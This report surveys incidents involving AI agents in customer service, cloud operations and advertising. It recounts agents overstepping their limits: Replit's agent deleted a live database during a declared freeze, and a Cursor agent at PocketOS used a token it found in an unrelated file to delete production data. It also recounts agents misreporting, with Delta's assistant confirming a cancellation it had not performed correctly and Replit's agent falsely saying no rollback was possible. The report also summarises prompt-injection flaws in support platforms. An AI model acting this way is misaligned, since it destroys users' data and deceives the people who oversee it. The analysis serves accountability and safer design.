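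Delta's announcement the following week, *More control, fewer taps*, supports this explanation, stating that Concierge "only supports full-itinerary cancellations". If the same limit applied on 3 August, the agent had no tool for cancelling only part of an itinerary. It should have told her so or escalated the request to a person. Instead, it seems to have used the closest tool it had and reported success.

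A permission check like those AWS sells might well have allowed this call, because passengers can cancel their own tickets. The app lacked a confirmation step between the request and the cancellation. It could have shown her the flights it was about to cancel, taken from the reservation system rather than the model, and waited for her to accept. View from the Wing argues that Delta should also have quoted the new price first, since a higher fare for the changed trip may have been correct under its rules.

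The same blog points out that human airline staff make this mistake too. In July 2026 a Virgin Atlantic employee cancelled a reader's confirmed business-class ticket without permission. The airline first said it couldn't fix the problem, then agreed to pay for a replacement. Elliott Advocacy's *An agent error turns a simple return trip into a costly odyssey* describes a couple whose flight home from Athens disappeared from their booking after a Delta employee on the phone changed an earlier leg of the trip. They paid $435 for a new reservation. So the Concierge case doesn't show that Delta's software is worse than its human staff. The blog's concern is scale, because a faulty workflow can repeat the same error in thousands of bookings, rather than one at a time as a careless employee would.

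Delta was expanding Concierge quickly. In June its marketing chief said that the assistant had reached 5% of app users, that cancellations and rebooking were working really well, and that Delta planned to reach 100% the next month. By 10 July more than half of app users had it, chief executive Ed Bastian told investors, according to PYMNTS's *Delta AI Assistant Boosts Customer Satisfaction Scores 25 Points During Travel Disruptions*. Delta kept the "beta" label when it opened Concierge to all members of its loyalty programme, which Airways dates to 10 August, one week after the complaint.

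Delta's figures can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen. The airline reports thousands of customer interactions and strong satisfaction, but an interaction can be a question about a suitcase, and the announcement doesn't give the number of cancellations. On the July call, Delta said that several digital tools together had raised its Net Promoter Score (a measure of how willing customers are to recommend a company) during disruptions by 25 points. The score could rise substantially even if the assistant sometimes cancelled the wrong flight.

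Delta may since have decided that it needs firmer limits. In December 2026 AWS named it as a customer working with Greenlight, the rule-drafting service described earlier, to make sure that rebookings follow the airline's policies. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that the example on stage was a family of four who must all end up on the same flight. A rule against cancelling any flight that the passenger hasn't named would be of the same type. However, this was a sales presentation about something still in development.

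### Other changes to accounts and bookings

The Meta support bot that reportedly helped attackers take over Instagram accounts is another case of a support system taking actions as well as answering questions. The Delta passenger, unlike those attackers, made an ordinary request, so a filter for malicious messages would not have helped her.

Gadget's *Airline's AI rebooks without asking* reports that American Airlines' automated system moved two passengers to later connections they hadn't requested, and that gate staff reportedly couldn't reverse such changes. One of the passengers got her original flight back by phoning. The article calls for caution because its byline is an AI bot's, and it doesn't establish that a language model made the decisions. American introduced the system in 2023 to rebook people after cancellations and delays, and it may be older, rule-based automation.

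### Weaknesses in ticket platforms

Many companies run their support desks on the same few platforms, so security researchers look for flaws in those platforms. A support desk is an awkward place for an agent because anyone can write to it, and whatever reads the message usually has access to customer records.

In September 2025 Noma Security disclosed a prompt injection weakness of this type in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. Text that an outsider entered in a public web form could later lead the agent to send customer data outside the company. Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses to which its agents can send anything, a fix that didn't depend on training the model to recognise bad instructions.

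In January 2026 the security company AppOmni described a weak identity check in ServiceNow's software, which runs many companies' internal IT help desks. An outsider could have used it to pose as an employee and give orders to the company's AI agents. ServiceNow had already fixed the systems it hosts in October 2025 and knew of no case in which anyone had used the flaw. Login bugs like this are much older than language models, but agents increase what an intruder can do, because someone who gets in as an employee can have the agent carry out whatever work the company has delegated to it.

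Both are near misses, since neither disclosure identified a customer who lost data or money. They still matter more than a flaw in one shop's bot, because a mistake by the vendor exposes every company on the platform until the vendor fixes it.

### Who pays

*Moffatt* doesn't settle that companies must honour what their bots promise, though people often cite it for that. The tribunal handles claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners explains, and its decision doesn't bind courts in the United States, according to a legal analysis that Mondaq published in October 2026. Rivers compensated Moffatt for relying on a careless statement, rather than enforcing the bot's offer as a contract. That claim required the reliance to be reasonable and to have caused a real loss.

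Under that test, the British customer would struggle to argue that relying on the discount was reasonable after spending an hour persuading the bot to raise it from 25% to 80%. A full refund would also leave little loss to compensate. A British court would apply its own law and might also consider whether the chat and the order formed a contract. But nothing in the Air Canada reasoning suggests that the shop would have to supply £8,000 of goods for £1,600.

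In the Delta case, the false confirmation was a misstatement like the one in *Moffatt*, but it didn't cause the main loss. The passenger lost her flight because Delta cancelled it, and she would have lost it even if she hadn't believed the chat. A claim that the airline cancelled her ticket without her permission seems to fit better than one about misleading information.

That also weakens the usual protection, a disclaimer. Delta's terms of use for the beta, in a version from before Concierge could cancel flights, tell customers not to rely on its responses and disclaim responsibility for any losses from taking part. Customers can check an answer elsewhere before relying on it, but they can't take the same precaution against an agent that cancels the wrong flight, because the seat is gone by the time they check. In a dispute, the disclaimer about losses would matter more than the warning,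 if a court accepted it.

According to Mondaq's analysis, disclaimers are likely to count for less when the company puts the bot inside its official app, gives it access to the customer's account and makes human staff hard to reach. This is an argument about how courts should reason, and *Moffatt* supports it only indirectly, because Air Canada never produced the terms it wanted to rely on. Customers harmed by an agent's action currently have good arguments but little case law to support them.

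The sums are usually too small for a lawsuit, so in practice the outcome depends on whether an employee has the authority to fix the problem. Virgin Atlantic's customer got a replacement ticket without going to court. Delta's staff reportedly refused to fix a problem that Delta's own systems had created, and it's hard to blame the language model for that refusal.

### California's 15-minute rule

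From 1 January 2027, a law known as AB 1609 will require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally to offer their Californian customers a way to reach a person instead of a bot. It applies wherever the company has its headquarters. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), customers must be able to ask for a person in ordinary words or through a simple menu choice, on every platform where the company provides customer service. The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them an appointment within one business day. After that, it must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

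The duty applies during regular business hours. It doesn't require a 15-minute response to emails, web forms or voicemail, and companies without a phone line don't have to open one. Hospitals, credit-reporting agencies and some utility services are exempt. The law also forbids large companies from presenting a bot as human and requires them to disclose that it's a bot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. A bot that signs its messages "Sam" would need this disclosure.

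Government Technology reports that Assemblymember Zbur, who wrote the bill, originally wanted a five-minute limit and that lobbyists at one point asked for an hour. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee justified the bill by saying that "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies, harms people with urgent problems such as a disputed debt. A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union with an obvious interest in keeping human agents on the phones, sponsored the bill.

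Enforcement is fairly weak. Only public prosecutors can bring a case under the law itself, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company satisfies the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable practices designed to meet the targets. The text doesn't specify whether each customer left waiting counts as a separate violation. If not, the fines hardly matter to a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. Consumers could still cite a breach in a claim under the state's general law against unfair competition, according to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*.

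AB 1609 would have done little for the people in the cases above. Moffatt and the Delta passenger both reached a human, who declined to pay. The rule gives customers a right to talk to a person, but it doesn't require the company to let that employee reverse what the AI agent did. It also applies only when a customer asks for a person, so it can't help someone who believes the AI agent's answer and never asks.

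It may still change how companies set up their agents. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a person into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This pricing benefits companies that use Zendesk, since they don't pay for failed attempts, but it also means that Zendesk earns more when its agent doesn't escalate.

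### Why wrongly closed tickets stay private

None of these cases involves the most ordinary failure, in which the agent closes a ticket without solving the problem. The system marks the request as resolved while the bill is still wrong or the parcel is still missing. This is probably far more common than an invented policy, but it leaves very little evidence that anyone outside the company can find.

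The customers whose cases became public had unusual advantages. Moffatt had a screenshot and was stubborn enough to pursue a few hundred dollars for more than a year. Cursor's customers were programmers who use the same forums and could compare notes within hours. The Delta passenger had two contradictory documents and found a blogger willing to read them. When an AI agent wrongly treats a complaint about a $30 charge as resolved, the customer has none of these advantages. They write again, phone, or give up, and if they give up, the company counts the complaint as resolved.

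Suppose an agent closes 50,000 tickets a month and gets 2% of them wrong, leaving 1,000 customers with an unsolved problem. If one in ten of them comes back, the company sees 100 reopened tickets. If one in a thousand writes a public post that anybody notices, one case a month becomes public. These numbers are invented, but nearly all the errors would still be missing from the public record if the real proportions were somewhat different.

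Mondaq's analysis describes a bot that replies politely to "I dispute this transaction" but never passes the message to the department that handles disputes. Under US credit card rules, a formal billing dispute must generally reach the lender in writing, at its designated address, within 60 days of the first statement with the error. A chat message may not qualify. If the bot closes the ticket and the customer assumes the dispute is under way, the deadline can pass even though nobody wrote anything false. For electronic transfers, even a spoken notice can start the bank's duty to investigate, but whether a message to a chatbot counts depends on its content and the bank's procedures.

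Failures at internal IT help desks are even harder to observe from outside. An employee whose problem isn't solved will ask a colleague or open another ticket, and has good reason not to complain about the employer in public. The result is lost working hours, or a security warning that nobody followed up because the bot told the employee it didn't need escalating. Unless the failure leads to an outage or a breach, the only record of it would be in the company's own logs.

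Companies could use those logs to answer most of the open questions if they checked a random sample of closed tickets and asked the customers whether their problem was solved. AB 1609 doesn't require such checks, or any reporting on how agents close tickets. A New York City proposal, mentioned in the same PYMNTS article, would at least make companies keep records of automated interactions for three years. A customer with a dispute could then point to the company's copy of the conversation, even without a screenshot.

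## Case reports from cloud operations

A deleted customer database is harder to hide than a wrongly closed support ticket because customers soon notice, so the public cases from live computer systems are fairly detailed. The evidence that an AI agent caused the damage is much more uneven, ranging from the hosting company's own confirmation to a Reddit post that no longer exists.

| Case | Damage | Evidence of an agent's role |
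|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database deleted, later restored | User's posts; Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | One service down in one Chinese region, reportedly for 13 hours | Four unnamed sources; Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but blames access settings |
| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | Four severe incidents in a week | Amazon says one involved bad advice from an AI tool, which an engineer followed |
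| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and backups deleted, later restored | Founder's account; the hosting company confirmed the command |
| A personal website, July 2026 | 22 database tables reset | One Reddit post |
| A developer's project, September 2026 | 48,218 files deleted | One Reddit post, since deleted |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Edited television season lost | Unnamed sources; the broadcaster denies it |

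### Replit

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a platform whose AI agent builds and runs applications from plain-language requests, and posting about it on X. He declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing in the live system. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

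The agent deleted the production data without having to find a password or get around a block. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had been working in development and that the deletion should never have been possible. The freeze also seems to have existed only as an instruction to the agent. Masad said afterwards that Replit was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without putting their code at risk, which would have been less urgent if the platform could already enforce a freeze.

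The cause of the deletion is less clear. Fortune reports that the agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but this comes from the agent's own explanation.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin soon posted that "the rollback did work", as LatestLY shows. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still describes him as unable to roll back, shortly before citing Masad's statement that the company had backups.

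Fortune mentions no customer harmed by the deletion, so the lasting harm was probably small. The agent's false answer could have made the harm much larger, because a user who believed it might have started rebuilding the data by hand or given up on the data.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened to its database in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, the company's test copy of its system.

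The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single delete request, and according to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained production data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so both were lost.

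The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which got the firms working again. But firms that had signed up during those three months no longer had accounts in the database, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

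Accounts differ on whether Railway recovered the data, mostly because people wrote them at different times. Crane's long post dates from 25 April, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) includes that update. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer was running again "with all their data".

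Techzine, however, reported on 1 May that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from the past few months. Its article doesn't mention the update of 27 April and closely follows Crane's first account, so it most likely describes the situation that weekend. The two later statements are better evidence because they come from the companies involved, which had been arguing in public two days earlier. PocketOS's data was therefore missing for about three days. The remaining doubt is whether all of it was recovered, as Railway said. The rental firms had presumably been entering new bookings into the old copy in the meantime, and neither company has described how they merged that copy with the recovered data.

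The recovery surprised people who knew Railway's rules. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and asked for help on Railway's forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletions through the API (the interface that programs use) were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in Railway's dashboard. So Railway already knew that programs, including agents, could delete a volume without the protection of a recovery period.

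Abdelwahab explains that Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" off-site in case of events like a hardware failure. These rescued PocketOS, but they wouldn't have helped with every deletion. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for the same rescue after a command deleted the contents of a database but left the volume in place. The reply was that this was a very different scenario, because Railway had kept a snapshot to protect against the deletion of whole volumes. PocketOS was lucky that its agent deleted the entire disk. If the agent had emptied the database's tables instead, the rental firms would have seen the same damage, but the data might have been lost permanently.

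Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but the process of creating a token didn't make that choice obvious, and the easiest route gave too much access. Both may be partly right, because these narrower tokens limit where a token works, while Crane had wanted to limit what it could do. A token for the production project might still have been able to delete the production volume, even if PocketOS only needed it for domains.

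Crane, who had contacted lawyers, had obvious reasons to blame the vendors, and Railway had obvious reasons to play down its part. But both published the same delete command, and they agree that the agent found the token on its own, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that Railway's API carried out the request without requiring confirmation. Their agreement makes PocketOS the best-documented case of the group. Railway has since extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions through the API. When Tom's Hardware reported on the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

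### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, stopped working in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises that report, engineers had allowed Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but here the engineers could make them without it. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper of at least two such outages, both "small but entirely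 foreseeable".

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The company had told the Financial Times it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless someone changes the setting.

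Neither Amazon nor the newspaper disputes that Cost Explorer went down in one Chinese region, that Kiro was involved, that the engineer had broader permissions than intended, or that AWS later introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The two details that made the story famous, the 13-hour length and Kiro's decision to "delete and recreate" the environment, have weaker support because they come from the newspaper's unnamed sources. In its published reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length or address whether Kiro deleted the environment.

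Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. People often read this as a denial that the second outage happened at all, but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. The dispute is therefore about which part of the company it hit. The Financial Times's sources connected it with Amazon Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI tools.

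The two explanations of the December outage can both be true. Excessive permissions allowed the deletion, and Kiro's choice, if the sources are right, caused it. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have done the same. That is true, but an engineer with the same permissions might not have chosen to tear down a live environment to make a change. AWS's internal review of the outage might settle the question, but Amazon hasn't published it.

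The review might also show how much autonomy Kiro had. If its default approval setting was active, somebody approved the deletion, perhaps without reading it closely. If the engineers had turned the setting off, Kiro acted alone. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" is weak evidence that Kiro acted alone, because it is a single remark about two events.

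This was a small outage by AWS's standards. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) notes that a 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier had disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, so older, rule-based automation did far more damage that autumn than Kiro did.

### Amazon's retail site in March 2026

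Three weeks after the dispute over Kiro, a similar one began over Amazon's online shop. The site had four severe incidents in a week. In one, on 5 March, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares what reporters found in internal documents with what Amazon said publicly.

The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the failures. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that line before the meeting. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's infrastructure, acknowledged that best practices for using generative AI weren't yet fully established. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical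 parts of the site.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, and pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected parts of its first report.

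If Amazon's account is accurate, an engineer made the change after following an AI tool's bad advice, so this wasn't an agent outage. Amazon also called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with that account. It argues more convincingly in the same statement that its systems should have kept one team's mistake from spreading so far.

According to the headline of Roytburg's article, the inaccurate advice crashed the site, but Amazon didn't say whether the advice led to the six-hour failure or a much smaller one. The deleted line is more interesting because it concerns a longer pattern and suggests that someone inside Amazon saw AI-assisted changes as part of the problem. But without the list of incidents behind it, an outsider can't tell whether the finding Amazon removed was wrong or just embarrassing.

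In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Corey Quinn (2026), a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, finds Amazon's reaction telling. He can't remember AWS ever publishing a demand that the newspaper correct its coverage of an ordinary outage. Now Amazon had published two corrections in three weeks, both about AI. This is good evidence that Amazon, which sells these tools, is sensitive about the subject, but it doesn't help establish what caused the outages.

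### Later deletions

Reports of deletions continued through 2026, mostly with less evidence behind them.

In July, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a website they were building. According to a retelling of the post by SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command empties a scratch database and rebuilds the structure there step by step, but the agent gave it the address of the live database instead.

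The agent reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared because it was rebuilding from outdated instructions that didn't include them. The site was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources.

Nobody else has confirmed this, but the explanation is specific enough to be plausible, and the failure would be easy to reproduce on a test system. A common safeguard, a filter that blocks commands containing words such as "delete" or "drop", would have let this command through, because it normally makes a harmless comparison and was destructive only because of the address.

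The September case is weaker evidence. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a Reddit post, since deleted, in which a developer had asked the coding agent Claude Code to rebuild a copy of a project. The existing script couldn't refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own clean-up script, which protected linked folders but not the folders nested inside them. The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. The agent had copied only 7,332 files from an older version, so 48,218 were lost, including parts of the project's version history, which would normally have allowed the developer to undo the damage. The developer admitted to not having kept proper copies elsewhere. The report describes no customers or live service, so the case is more relevant to backups on a developer's machine than to cloud operations.

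In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* five weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats the sources' estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

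The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edited material was lost and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Mastiff still has the raw footage, but its backup system failed, so editors have to start again.

TV4's position on the cause changed within a day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4 first said it knew nothing about any AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said this wasn't a case of an AI agent acting independently, which left open the possibility that an employee had misused an AI tool. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI".

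That last statement is a direct denial, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* points out that TV4 hasn't published the investigation. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Because the claim rests on unnamed sources and the denial on an unpublished investigation, the case doesn't belong in a count of agent incidents for now. Some counts will probably include it anyway, because headlines in several languages blame an AI agent.

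### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this "the agent on the record", and the quote made headlines around the world. Replit's agent had similarly written that it "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. It also rated the damage at 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes.

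A language model answers "why did you do that?" as it answers any other question, by continuing the text in front of it. In this case, that text includes the commands it ran, their results, the rules in its prompt and an upset user's question, but no record of the computation that led the model to choose the command. The model can compare the log with the rules and describe the mismatch in the first person, so these texts read like testimony from someone who was there. A different model that had never touched the database could write the same account from the same log.

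The agent's answer also depends on the question. If an angry user asks why the agent ignored its instructions, the most natural reply is an apology with a list of broken rules. A person might write "panicked" after a disaster at work, but there's little reason to think the word describes anything that happened in the software.

The Replit case shows that such statements can be unreliable even on simple matters of fact. In the same conversation, the agent wrongly said that the database could not be recovered. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the database. If an agent is wrong about whether a rollback will work, which anyone can test, its account of its own motives deserves even less trust.

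The Verge similarly advised readers to take the details of the PocketOS incident "with a grain of salt" because some came from the chatbot. But most of the sequence has better evidence. Crane knew what the token was for, the command shows what the agent did, and Railway could see the request on its side. The confession adds only the agent's supposed reason, a mistaken belief that the deletion would affect only staging.

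That reason may well be correct. It fits the sequence of events, and Abdelwahab offers a similar explanation, that agents often don't recognize which volume a business depends on. Someone could test it by recreating the situation with dummy data and running the agent a hundred times with a note that staging and production share the volume, and a hundred times without the note. If the note prevented most of the deletions, the false belief probably mattered. Any reasoning the agent wrote before sending the command would be more useful than the confession, because the model produced it before anyone was upset, though such reasoning can also be incomplete.

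An agent's message can still be a useful warning. According to the July developer, Claude Opus 5 stopped on its own and reported that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer could immediately check the claim about the database. A prompt report limits the damage, whether or not the agent understands what went wrong.

### Coding agents and operations agents

Replit's agent was building an application, the PocketOS agent was working on a test copy, and the July and September agents were helping developers with their projects. None of them had been deployed by a company to monitor its systems and respond to alarms. They reached important data because something within their reach, such as a shared database or a forgotten token, gave them access.

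Kiro comes closest to the other category. It's a coding tool, but if the senior AWS employee described the outages correctly, engineers were using it to "resolve an issue" in a live system, which is operations work. The Financial Times's account suggests this was risky because a tool treated as an extension of the engineer can do everything the engineer can, including things unrelated to the task.

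A dedicated operations agent usually gets its own role. AWS's agent can't delete anything, so it couldn't have repeated the PocketOS deletion through its ordinary tools, though it could still make a bad change that it's permitted to make.

The absence of cases does not show that operations agents are safe. AWS's agent, for example, has been able to make changes for only a few months. A company whose on-call agent prolongs an outage may also report a single cause publicly and mention the agent's contribution only in its internal review.

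These cases are useful warnings about credentials and backups for a company that wants to put an agent on call, but they don't show how often an agent with a carefully chosen role would misread an alarm or apply the wrong repair. A company without an operations agent may still be exposed, because its developers' coding agents might already be able to reach production.

### Has an agent's rollback caused harm?

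No public case described here involves an agent starting a rollback that itself did the damage. The titles of the AI Incident Database's entries on live systems don't indicate one either. But nobody has searched systematically for such cases, so one may exist in a company's outage report or a forum thread. Microsoft and others report automatic rollbacks that worked, but companies have less reason to publish the ones that didn't.

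Two of the deletions resemble a bad rollback, although neither agent was trying to undo a faulty change. The July agent rebuilt a live database from outdated instructions, which emptied it and returned its structure to an earlier version. The agent apparently didn't intend to change the live database at all. In December, Kiro reportedly removed an environment to recreate it.

The Replit agent made the opposite mistake when it wrongly ruled out a rollback, which was the right remedy. An operations agent that did the same during an outage would leave a faulty release running and prolong the outage for customers. The team might never learn that the agent had dismissed the quickest fix.

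The clearest example of the harm a rollback can do is one that people carried out. When Crane's team restored the three-month-old backup, PocketOS's customers could work again, but everything they had entered since the backup was missing, and Stripe kept charging firms whose accounts no longer existed. Restoring the old copy was reasonable because the alternative that weekend was no data at all. An agent that rolled back a working database would cause the same mismatch without that justification. The usual alarms might not catch it, because a database missing three months of bookings can still answer every query without an error.

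## Case reports from advertising

A company can misspend its advertising budget without anyone outside noticing, so there is much less public evidence of these failures than of deleted databases. The best-documented overspending, in 2024, came from Meta's own bidding software, not from a language-model agent.

### Meta's Advantage+ campaigns

Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns worldwide in autumn 2022. The advertiser uploads pictures and text, picks a goal such as purchases on Instagram, and sets a budget. Meta's software then selects who sees the ads and sets the bid for each view.

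On 14 February 2024, RC Williams, co-founder of the Philadelphia agency 1-800-D2C, checked the agency's ad campaigns for two clients. They had spent about 75% of each client's daily budget in under a couple of hours, according to The Verge's *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024). The price of a thousand ad views, normally under $28, had reached roughly $250, and the ads had brought in almost no revenue. At $250, an advertiser gets 4,000 views for $1,000, compared with about 36,000 at $28, so a budget can run out within hours even if Meta shows fewer ads than usual.

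Williams said the overspending kept recurring over the following weeks and that the campaigns did not keep to the agency's cost caps, which are supposed to limit what an advertiser pays for each result. In early April the agency stopped using Advantage+ and went back to setting up campaigns by hand, which took perhaps 10 to 20 minutes longer. Another agency, Node Media, stopped using Advantage+ for a couple of clients.

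None of these advertisers gave The Verge a dollar figure for their losses, so the total is unknown. Meta refunded Williams's agency for the February incident almost a month later, after several attempts to get an answer.

Meta gave different people different explanations. It told Williams there had been a platform bug on 14 February and apologised, but didn't say what the bug had done. Its representatives told Adriel Darvish, who runs a handbag and jewellery company, that they knew of no glitch. In mid-April a spokesperson told The Verge that Meta had fixed "a few technical issues" and that the system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers. Meta later clarified that those fixes concerned its ad platform generally, not just Advantage+.

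The events of 14 February are well established, since Meta admitted a bug and paid a refund. The later complaints are harder to judge because online ads were getting more expensive everywhere, and an advertiser with bad results in March may simply have been paying the new market price.

In a similar incident on a Sunday in spring 2023, Meta's software had broken advertisers' cost caps in the early morning, when few people were shopping. AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base* put the overspending at tens if not hundreds of millions of dollars, without explaining the estimate. Meta's sales representatives attributed it at least partly to a tool for campaigns that move people between websites and apps. The eight advertisers and two Meta employees who spoke to AdExchanger expected only partial refunds, after weeks of assessment.

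A Meta representative assured one marketing chief that no campaign had exceeded its daily cap by more than 25%. But the overrun can understate the loss. If a shop with a $10,000 daily budget spends $12,500 on heavily overpriced ads at four in the morning, the overrun is $2,500, but the shop may have wasted the entire $12,500.

In both years, Meta's software placed the bids and Meta's platform enforced the advertisers' limits. A platform's cap can contain an outside agent's mistake, but it's much weaker protection against a fault in the platform itself. Meta also kept the money from the overpriced ads until it paid refunds, which AdExchanger compared to an interest-free loan from its customers.

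The AI Incident Database lists the 2024 case as Incident 696. Counting it as an AI incident is reasonable, but the case provides little evidence about what happens when a company gives Claude or GPT access to its ad account.

Older automation already controls a lot of advertising money. According to Search Engine Journal's *Why Your AI Ad Strategy Is Only As Good As Your Data*, Advantage+ now accounts for 35% of US retail ad spend on Meta, and more than a million advertisers have adopted Performance Max, Google's equivalent. A small pricing error in one of these systems could easily cost advertisers more in total than a dramatic mistake by one company's agent.

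### Ads that nobody requested

More recent complaints concern the content of the ads. Ad Age's *Meta and Google's AI can create ads without asking* (July 2026) warned advertisers about unrequested AI-generated ads and pointed to settings in Meta's platform that allow automated adjustments. After an advertiser approves one version of an ad, such settings mean the platform can later show customers another version without asking again.

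The examples in AdExchanger's *Meta’s Slop Problem; What’s A Media Buyer To Do?* are all from Meta. One ad for the outdoor retailer REI showed a bicycle with two handlebars. Another put a man at the centre of a campaign for a women's networking group. Advertisers were more upset about ads that altered the product itself, because a customer might not notice the change until the product arrived.

When Business Insider asked about these ads, a Meta spokesperson pointed to the terms of service, which make the advertiser responsible for reviewing what the AI produces. That rule is fair if the advertiser sees the new version before it runs, but if the platform makes the change on its own and publishes it immediately, the advertiser can review it only after customers have seen it.

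The documented harm is small. Brands had to deal with annoyed and confused customers, but the complaints don't include figures for lost sales or returned goods. Some advertisers have decided the errors are worth tolerating. Jessica Gleim, an ads consultant who has encountered them, still calls Meta the best platform because of its data.

These systems generate images and text, so they're closer to language-model agents than a bidding algorithm is. But they belong to the platform and work inside its limits, and are not agents that an advertiser has deployed to manage its money.

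### No named company so far

There seems to be no public case in which a named company's language-model agent misspent an advertising budget. A trade forum or a court file may contain one, and nobody has searched every language or every trade publication. But the press has covered Meta's bidding errors in detail, and would presumably also report it if a famous brand's agent misspent its budget.

The trade press mostly reports fears. Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying* quotes Henry Webster of the agency KSM Media, who worried at a conference in May 2026 that an agent might "blow a quarter's worth of budget in a weekend". Another attendee, who was anonymous, said that a model will reinterpret a buyer's intent over time and start to break its limits. The attendee may have seen this happen, but the article names no campaign or sum.

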